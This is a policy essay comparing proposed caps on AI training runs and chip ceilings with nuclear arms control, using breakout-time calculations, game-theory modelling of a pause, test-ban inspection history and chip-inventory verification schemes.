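A cap on large training runs lets companies keep serving customers with the models they already have. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers. Companies could use the chips freed by the cap to provide more of these services. Society would lose the possibly large benefits of better models, but nobody would lose a service they already use.

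The drawback is that the chips that could be used to break the cap stay in daily use, and their number keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A run cap would allow that growth to continue, and each addition would shorten the breakout time. For as long as the cap lasted, inspectors would have to check how all these chips were being used.

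### The case for a hardware ceiling

A ceiling on chips directly limits computing capacity, so a party that wants to exceed it must first obtain more chips, which takes time and leaves purchase records. The ceiling also limits how many copies of a dangerous model anyone can run, which a cap on training runs does not.

The harm from a compute ceiling depends on how low it is and on what companies give up first. Suppose a ceiling halved Anthropic's fleet and the company used all the remaining chips to serve customers. Paid and free services accounted for at most 34 percent of its compute spending in early 2026, so the remaining chips could run all of them at first. But spending on paying customers had grown 2.3-fold in a year. At that rate, and if spending is a fair guide to chip use, the smaller fleet would be full within about six months, with nothing left for research.

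Greater efficiency would partly offset the loss of services under a compute limit. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the same year, six times as fast as its serving costs, though price changes may account for some of the difference. A fixed number of chips can therefore provide more services each year. With the same improvements, those chips could also train a more capable model.

A national ceiling would affect many companies that never train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Others use their chips for work such as choosing advertisements and generating video. A ceiling could exempt these users, but that would leave chips capable of training outside the limit.

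### Would voters and companies accept a low ceiling?

Strong demand could make a low ceiling politically impossible to maintain. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing power than it has. People would notice higher prices and slower services at once, but they would not see a disaster that the ceiling had prevented.

Companies have also committed large sums to future chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives that figure for a single developer, and Tom's Hardware reaches roughly $800 billion by adding maximum amounts, minimum payments and estimates. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Under a low ceiling, someone would still have to pay for the chips that couldn't be switched on, and governments would probably face demands for compensation.

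This is a strong argument about present politics, but governments have accepted comparable losses when they thought the danger was real. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and by late 2013 every reactor was offline. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a threat that led rivals to cooperate quickly. It also notes that American chip export controls already affect harmless uses in more than a dozen countries. This precedent is weaker because most people who lose AI services under those controls can't vote in American elections.

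A freeze at the current number of chips would be easier to accept than a reduction, but it would leave fleets of more than a million H100-equivalents in place. Governments could instead limit how many chips a party may connect with fast links, which would interfere with large training runs more than with most services. They could also exempt new inference-only chips from the ceiling. If a fleet quadrupled each year and every new chip were inference-only, training-capable chips would make up only a sixteenth of the fleet after two years, but their number would not change. The exemption would therefore protect customers without reducing the capacity for a prohibited run.

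## How quickly could an inference fleet carry out a prohibited training run?

An inference fleet threatens an agreement only if its owner could finish a prohibited training run before anyone stopped it. The time the run would take is the fleet's breakout time, a measure that became well known in debates over Iran's nuclear programme.

### A bomb's worth of uranium in a year

For a uranium programme, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) puts Iran's at two to three months before its 2013 interim deal and about 12 months under the full 2015 agreement. American officials relied heavily on breakout time. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), Secretary of State Kerry repeatedly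 promised to lengthen Iran's from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year".

The advocacy group JINSA (2022) lists four factors that set the number: the size of the uranium stockpile, how enriched it already is, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. The calculation is a division:

**breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges do per year**

The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimated how long Iran would have needed before the agreement to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each doing up to 1 SWU a year, so it would have needed six to seven months. If it had started with uranium it had already enriched to 3.5 percent, it would have needed three months with the same centrifuges.

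The 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 agreement left enriching uranium would take 13 months to make enough for a bomb from natural uranium. The agreement also limited the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. That gas contained about a third of the uranium-235 a bomb needs, which would save two to three months, but reconnecting the machines would take some time, so the total comes to roughly a year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that the agreement also restricted enrichment research. That restriction is a closer precedent for limits on AI research than any test ban, because better centrifuges shorten breakout time much as better training algorithms do.

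Breakout time covers only producing the uranium. Former American officials thought that turning it into a weapon could take about another year, according to the Arms Control Association. Breakout time also does not measure intent. Iran's fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, but the State Department still judged that Iran was not engaged in key weapons work.

### What became of the agreement

The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran stayed in full compliance for another year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and then exceeded the limits step by step until its breakout time was down to three or four months. It also gained experience with better centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association (2024) describes that knowledge as irreversible.

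Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The head of the IAEA said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports that European governments brought back UN sanctions that September. The 2015 nuclear agreement's ten-year term ended in October.

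A second war began in late February 2026. In mid-November, inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was, and negotiations on new limits had never started, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

The number of centrifuges matters little once most of the enrichment work is done. The stockpile needs only another 564 SWU, and a tenth of that is enough for one bomb. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement allowed could do that tenth in under five days.

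### The same calculation for chips

A fleet of AI chips has a breakout time of

**switching time + FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × working speed of each chip).**

The table assumes a prohibited run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs with public estimates, on chips that again work at 40 percent of peak. It leaves out switching time. The last two columns also assume that training algorithms become three times as efficient within a year, which is near the low end of the estimates for recent progress.

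| H100-equivalents | Today | After a year, same fleet | After a year, doubled fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 5 days | 2.4 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 24 days |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 4 months | 2 months |

A one-year breakout time therefore requires a ceiling of about 40,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI probably used about 870,000 to serve customers at the end of 2025, and a fleet that size could finish the run in 17 days. To keep the breakout time at a year while algorithms improve threefold annually, the ceiling would have to fall to about 13,000 after one year and 4,400 after two.

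These figures depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Nuclear analysts disagree much less about how much material a bomb needs. JINSA uses 20 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, while the Arms Control Association uses 25. A million chips would take more than nine months to train a dangerous AI model if it needs 10^28 FLOP, but in theory only seven hours if it needs 10^25.

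A very strict cap on training runs makes the problem worse, because a fleet can exceed it sooner. Scher and colleagues set their upper limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. A million chips could in theory reach that total in 42 minutes, and a country could have only 79 chips if the breakout time had to be one year. No limit on chip numbers that leaves room for commercial AI services can provide a long breakout time for a run that small, so inspectors would have to control what the chips do.

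### What would slow the switch

The calculation assumes that the owner can use the entire fleet for one run, which is optimistic. Fleets usually occupy several sites, and sites built for inference may lack the fast links that training needs. If only a tenth of a million-chip fleet is suitable, the run takes 145 days instead of 14.

Governments could also add obstacles on purpose. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the memory of inference servers every few minutes, so that new versions of a model disappear before they have fully loaded. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to devise algorithms that work around such constraints, if they could do it at all without rapid AI-driven research. That would add a lot to a two-week breakout time. But a government that controls the building could remove the device that does the wiping. Removing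 it should alert inspectors, but the delay would last only as long as the removal took.

Hardware failures would slow the largest runs. At the rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Engineers can design software that keeps training without the failed machines, but the run would probably still get less than 40 percent of peak performance from its chips. At 20 percent, it would take 29 days.

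Developers also rarely get everything right at the first attempt. If a prohibited model needed four times as much computation for experiments as for the final run, a million chips would take 72 days to do both. A patient violator could do many of the experiments beforehand, in runs small enough to be legal, while collecting data and recruiting staff. This preparation would lengthen the whole project but might not give other countries more warning.

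Lost revenue is a weaker obstacle for a state than for a company. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so taking its services offline for 14 days would have cost it about $1.3 billion. A government that expected a decisive advantage might accept that loss. Keeping the run secret would be harder, because millions of customers would notice the outage within minutes. To avoid this, a violator could use only a tenth of the fleet, but the run would take ten times as long.

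### What would speed it up

A violator can train an existing model further instead of starting from nothing. If the existing model made nine-tenths of the computation unnecessary, 100,000 chips would need 14 days instead of 145. The fraction saved is uncertain and depends on what the violator wants the model to do, but most of the computation could already be complete when the agreement begins.

*AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes designing an AI pause around this problem. Governments would ban even some models that aren't yet dangerous, setting the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build a dangerous one. They could allow more chips if they permitted only weaker models, and vice versa. If somebody leaked a better training method, governments would tighten the limit on either chips or models.

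The essay argues that AI needs a wider margin than uranium because a stronger model helps its developers build the next one faster, while enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. That difference is real, but the essay is wrong to treat progress towards a bomb as linear, since most of the enrichment work goes into reaching reactor grade. Its argument about uncertainty is more convincing. Governments that estimate a breakout time of three years still have time to act if it turns out to be one year, but those that estimate one year may have only four months.

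The essay's target, a breakout time of two to three years, would also require governments to remove some current models, because the author thinks full automation of AI research may be only one or two years away. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. No method can verify that every copy is gone, so a cautious government would have to calculate the breakout time as though a rival had kept one.

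### Gan's agreement clock

A run cap without a hardware ceiling lets fleets keep growing, so breakout time shortens even if everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how this would affect a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower progresses in two ways, through its own research and through what it learns from the leader:

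**follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × gap in capability**

Capability here is an index, and speed is its change per month. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but each country's computing capacity doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The longer the follower waits before it cheats, the faster it can catch up. Closing the gap takes 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. That catch-up time is the leader's response window, in which it can discover the violation and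 restart its own programme before losing its lead.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. If p is the chance of being caught within the window, cheating doesn't pay as long as

**3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,**

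so p must be at least 32 percent. With a 12-month window, inspectors can achieve this with a monitoring system that would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more.

Complying is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, adequate monitoring would cost more than 1.5, so both countries would rather race.

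The next table shows how long the agreement lasts when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The planned pause is 36 months.

| Assumption | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
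| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the available time does not run out. By month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

These months depend on Gan's assumptions about the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, so they aren't forecasts. He took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He says he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he replaces his assumed risks of catastrophe with the scenario's much higher ones, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would consider a race so dangerous that its threat to restart wouldn't be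 credible.

The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only the final result matters, that kind of cheating gains the follower much less than the model's payoffs suggest.

Gan's standard for success is modest, because monitoring that barely deters cheating would miss 68 percent of attempts. A government that feared a catastrophe might want to miss no more than 10 percent. With a 12-month window, that would take about six times as much monitoring, which is three and a half times the most that either country in the example would pay for, so the agreement would fail on its first day.

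As long as compute grows while capability stands still, a later violation takes less time than an earlier one. This result depends much less on the assumed payoffs than the others do. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the compute that accumulates during a pause as "dry tinder" for a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. A hardware ceiling that held each country's compute constant would prevent this effect, though better algorithms could still shorten the time available to respond.

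The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1 percent, applied to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, is about 200,000 chips. If each equalled an H100 and somebody gathered them at one site, they could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 72 days.

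### Building a new site instead

A country under a low ceiling could also break out by building more capacity. According to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

If the four-month site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the prohibited run would end about nine months after construction began. A gigawatt site with a million chips would take 12 months to build and could then do the run in two weeks. A country with 40,000 permitted chips would need a year to do the run on those alone, so building the four-month site would be faster.

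A ceiling of 40,000 therefore guarantees a full year only if the country can't quickly get another 100,000 chips. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories and stored chips as well as working data centres. Outsiders can at least see construction, but converting an existing fleet to training may change nothing that a satellite can photograph.

Finke also uses the four-month figure to set a notice period, recommending that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws from an agreement so that the others can keep their lead if an outsider starts building a large site. He warns that construction may become faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long a country would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability from different starting points, and the construction times answer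 only part of that question.

### How low a ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on hardware gives protection only if

**breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond.**

Nuclear inspections have a rough standard for detection time. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). JINSA warned that a breakout time below two months could leave the United States and its partners too little time to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond effectively. If breakout took two months, a violation could go undetected for the first month, leaving governments only a month to act.

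Governments can take far longer to agree on a response than to detect a violation. Iran informed the IAEA before it began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in May 2019, so detection took no time, but UN sanctions returned more than six years later. This is an extreme case, because the American withdrawal had divided the countries that would have had to act together. Still, a long breakout time is of little use to governments that can't agree on a response. They could save time by agreeing in advance which findings by inspectors would trigger a response and what it would be, such as immediately cutting power to the site.

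The deadline for stopping a violation is also stricter for AI. A country with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to build the bomb, but a finished model is ready for use, so detection, decision and response must all happen before the training run ends.

The next table gives the largest fleet that would still need the stated time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, again ignoring switching time and assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

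| Time to detect, decide and respond | Largest fleet today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,030,000 | 344,000 | 115,000 |
| 30 days | 482,000 | 161,000 | 54,000 |
| 90 days | 161,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 13,000 | 4,400 |

Faster detection can therefore limit a prohibited run as much as a lower ceiling on chips, without reducing the computing power available to customers. If governments can cut the total time needed to discover and stop a run from 90 days to 30, they can allow three times as many chips. A country that wants to keep a million H100-equivalents for its AI services would have to convince its rivals that they could discover and stop a prohibited run within two weeks, and within five days a year later.

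## Which test-ban lessons still hold for a cap on training runs?

Test-ban negotiators spent years on limits that neither side could check perfectly, and some of what they learned applies to a cap on training runs. Other lessons depend on properties of nuclear explosions that training lacks, such as a signal that can be detected from other countries.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute between Washington and Moscow over on-site inspections was about how much doubt each could accept. The proposed number of inspections had been changing for years. In August 1960, according to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

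The American negotiator Arthur Dean says in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that a Soviet deputy foreign minister asked him in late October 1962 whether Washington could accept two or three inspections. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy as though Dean had agreed to about that number, and Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, but Moscow still would not accept more than three.

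An inspection team would have visited the site of a suspicious tremor to look for traces of an explosion. Suppose 100 tremors a year remained unexplained after instrument readings, and inspectors picked some of them at random to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
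| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. But none of these numbers gives certainty, and no seismologist can calculate whether a 27 percent risk of exposure would deter a state. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections it needed. The Harvard Crimson argued at the time that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

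The two sides never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which the Western powers had long favoured as a fallback. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, after nearly a decade of deliberation, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Countries could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, partly by collecting radioactive debris, so banning them required no inspectors on Soviet soil. But the treaty let weapons development continue. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, and those later tests were all underground.

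The test-ban debate showed that how much uncertainty to tolerate is a political choice, and that lesson holds fully for AI. Engineers can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to notice a secret training run of a given size, but governments have to decide what probability is good enough. In his August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the Canadian professor Mark Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. His example is cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban assumed that evasion would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

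Training spread across many small sites could play the same part in a debate about a cap on AI training runs. Opponents could cite Rahman's simulations, in which such training exceeded every threshold he examined. Supporters could cite the cost, the lower quality of the resulting models and the number of technicians who would have to keep quiet.

This kind of argument has already begun. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI says the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist. If "confidently" means near-certainty, the experiments so far support him. Whether a president should demand that much confidence is a separate question. Harris also expects a treaty to be a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it.

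Daley suggests having experts try to defeat the monitoring system before negotiators fix their positions. The experts would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the work and have others repeat it. A panel that both sides trust would handle the sensitive parts and publish only conclusions and uncertainty ranges, to avoid showing anyone how to evade monitoring. Politicians could still reject a treaty, but they would find it harder to present a hypothetical loophole as proven.

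### Drawing the line where inspectors can check it

The 1963 treaty banned tests that other states could detect from abroad and allowed those for which they wanted inspections. It did not separate dangerous tests from harmless ones, and neither did the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, which allowed explosions ten times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

A cap on training runs works in a similar way. Governments worry about what a model can do, but computation is easier to check. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party, while the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference are verifiable now or soon. (The evidence on telling training from inference suggests that "soon" is the better word.)

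Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts military AI with two Soviet missiles that shared a first stage. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable external measurement shows whether a military model would refuse an unauthorised order. The article concludes that AI has no independent physical signal to measure. That is true of a finished model's behaviour but too sweeping for training, which at least needs chips and electricity.

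The lesson holds only in part, because a limit that outsiders can check becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hid them. Such a site can perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so that is roughly the smallest 100-day run that outsiders could hope to notice. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today and training becomes six times as efficient each year, the same model will need less than 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in just under two years. If efficiency only triples each year, this will take about three years.

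Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity, so the largest training run that fits in an inconspicuous building keeps growing. Useful nuclear tests, by contrast, became harder to hide, because seismologists learned to recognise ever smaller explosions while the yield that weapons designers needed fell much more slowly.

Baker recognised this problem in 2023 and recommended updating any computing threshold so that it always covers high-risk development. This works only as long as inspectors can still check compliance when the threshold is lowered. Daley therefore treats a compute threshold as a warning indicator and expects governments will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Large runs would still be worth declaring, because they show who is trying to build the most advanced models, but a government could not assume that everything below the threshold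 was safe.

Companies that rent out chips could help check smaller runs. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip provider would confirm the notification before granting access. At first, the duty would apply only to large runs. The scheme suits rented chips because the provider already knows how many a customer is using. But an army, or a developer that owns its data centres, has no separate provider to check its claims.

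### Detecting a run before it ends

Seismologists detect a nuclear test after it has happened, which is usually good enough for a test ban. This is because the explosion has used up the bomb, the state often needs more tests to finish its design, and other governments can respond before that state has built many weapons.

This lesson fails for training. Once a run is complete, its owner can copy the model, and no inspector can prove that it has been deleted. Daley writes that a system that detects a prohibited run only after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Other countries could still use that information to prepare defences or restart their own programmes, and the prospect of punishment might deter the next violator.

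IAEA safeguards are a better precedent here. Panda and McKeon describe the agency's core task as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material in amounts that matter for a weapon. What counts as timely depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a bomb. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, but within a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

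For AI, the time available depends on the length of the run. Suppose that detection is equally likely on every day of a secret run, that it takes D days on average, and that governments then need r days to decide and cut the power. For a run that lasts T days, with T longer than r,

**chance of stopping it before it ends = 1 − e^(−(T − r) ÷ D).**

The table applies this to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with r set at seven days, which is fast for governments.

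| H100-equivalents | Length of run | Chance if detection takes 30 days on average | Chance if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 99% | Over 99% |
| 300,000 | 48 days | 75% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 22% | 53% |
| 3,000,000 | 5 days | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors have a chance to stop a training run that lasts months before it finishes, which they never have with an explosion, but larger fleets of chips shorten the run and leave them much less time. A threefold gain in training efficiency has about the same effect as moving down one row of the table. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping the 14-day run, inspectors would need to detect it within about three days on average. If they visited monthly, on the IAEA's pattern, a violator could start the run after one visit and finish before the next.

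Even these figures are generous, since they count a run as stopped if it is cut off on its last day. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the run in the table would pass the limit after 2 percent of its length, or about three days on 100,000 chips. If inspectors ended it on day 100, it would already have used 35 times the permitted computation, and the developer would have saved intermediate versions of the model. Stopping the run therefore has to include securing the site before anyone can copy those versions elsewhere.

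Baker argues that slow or unreliable detection undermines an agreement because it deters cheating less, makes violators more likely to succeed, and tempts states that would rather comply to cheat first in case others do. Daley concludes that monitoring has to continue throughout training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties prepared in advance. These penalties could escalate from closer inspection to loss of access to the other side's market.

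### Why monitoring from a distance isn't enough

Remote monitoring allowed the superpowers to ban atmospheric tests without opening their territory to each other's inspectors. It mostly fails for AI, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a prohibited model. A cap on training runs needs records or instruments from inside the building, which revives the Soviet objection that inspections would be used for spying.

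Daley describes a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement under which developers would have to declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare specified parts of those records with lists of chips and other evidence. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for an inspection under agreed restrictions, known as managed access.

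Daley thinks both countries might accept this if they doubt that a small lead would last. A country that believes its lead could become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. The two countries would also need help from other countries that host chips, since otherwise a developer could train abroad.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to its rival's facilities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the inspector could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can tolerate enough access to assure the inspector. This is hardest to achieve where permitted and prohibited work take place in the same facility, as they do in a data centre.

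Better analytical tools let an inspector detect a violation with less data, but Daley argues that they also let the inspector extract more secrets from any data collected. Regular confirmations that a laboratory's runs are within the limit might reveal how often it experiments. Patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. The rival could also store all this data and analyse it again years later with a stronger AI system.

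He describes a feedback loop in which a country that fears spying provides less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

The mechanism is plausible, but whether it makes agreement harder overall depends on which effect is larger, and Daley has no measurements of either. One counterexample from nuclear history is that better satellites exposed many Soviet and American secrets, yet also made SALT I possible. This worked partly because each side would have photographed the other anyway, so they gave away little extra by signing the treaty. By contrast, a rival gets a developer's training-run records from the developer only if an agreement requires it.

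Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means separating the evidence of compliance from other secrets. Lawfare describes a cryptographic way to do this. A developer runs agreed code on its private records and shows the inspector only the result, with proof that it used the right code and data. The result could be as simple as whether a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

Even such simple answers can leak information if an inspector may ask many questions. By choosing a new threshold each time, the inspector could halve the range of possible sizes with every answer, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. Daley therefore wants testers to measure what repeated questions reveal, especially when combined with other data. A proof about one run also does not cover chips whose work the developer left out of the records.

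The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several ways to limit disclosure with hardware:

- Some recent chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code together without seeing each other's private data. The board doubts that it would withstand every state's attacks.
- Power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering could be added to existing data centres. They protect secrets well because they can't read the computation itself, but for the same reason they prove less about it.
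- Rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for their most sensitive work.

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware inside chips can let states verify each other's compliance. The board's most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and its most pessimistic is that it can't be done.

Baker is hopeful that states can manage the secrecy problem, and points out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a useful precedent for declaring data centres. It is a weaker one for opening up training runs, because someone who sees the training code and data comes close to knowing how to build a model, while the location of a missile base doesn't show anyone how to build a missile.

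### How bad is one missed run?

Panda and McKeon, writing in September 2026, advise people who work on AI verification not to plan only for the worst case. They accept that governments can't ignore such cases when the stakes are high. American planners, for example, never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival can also push a government into damaging choices. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, likewise warns that comparing AI with nuclear war can revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

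Panda and McKeon also advise negotiators to define terms and procedures precisely, a task they call "really annoying (and critical)". For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, somebody has to decide whether three successive runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model count as one. They want governments to assemble technical advisers, set up an exchange between verification experts, and begin the technical work even if an agreement looks unlikely.

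The nuclear record supports starting work on monitoring early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban. Daley warns that AI won't allow that much time and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises.

The advice against worst-case planning is harder to apply to training runs than to nuclear tests, because a single missed run can matter more. If a weapons programme needs five tests, monitors with a 45 percent chance of detecting each one have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. To have the same chance of catching a developer who needs only one prohibited run, monitors must be 95 percent likely to detect that run. Smaller preparatory experiments may give them other chances to detect the work, but many of those experiments could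 be legal.

An agreement with imperfect monitoring could leave honest countries worse off than no agreement, because a secret run could give the cheat a lead that its rivals would have prevented by continuing to train. Accepting some undetected runs is therefore reasonable only if honest countries can recover from them, for instance by keeping the staff and equipment to restart their own programmes.

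American officials faced a version of this problem with the INF Treaty. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Verification could meet this standard even if it missed small violations.

A similar standard could work for training runs. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a secret run at twice the cap gives its developer the equivalent of about five months of algorithmic progress, while a run at 50 times the cap gives more than two years. Inspectors could accept a considerable chance of missing the smaller run if they were nearly certain to stop the larger one in time.

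## Which arsenal-ceiling lessons still hold for a limit on AI hardware?

A ceiling on hardware works only if the hardware can be counted reliably. The United States and the Soviet Union counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large, expensive and mostly hard to hide. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers. The world's AI chips come to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a single H100 fits in a backpack.

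The lesson that inspectors should count large objects holds only in part, because chips are small and numerous. But they come from very few factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Inspectors can count new chips at these few places instead of searching for them later.

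### An inventory from factory to data centre

Baker worked out how to carry out such a count with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. He presents this as a demonstration that the count is possible, not as a policy proposal.

1. At the factory, instruments on the machines record how many chips they make. Inspectors compare this with the factory's purchases of materials and check shipments at the gate.
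2. Every chip carries a unique identifier, which goes into a register with the chip's type and location.
3. Cameras and GPS devices follow each shipment to its data centre.
4. At the data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register, and the operator has to produce those chips. Inspectors also count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips ahead of them.
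5. When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors watch its destruction. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until then.

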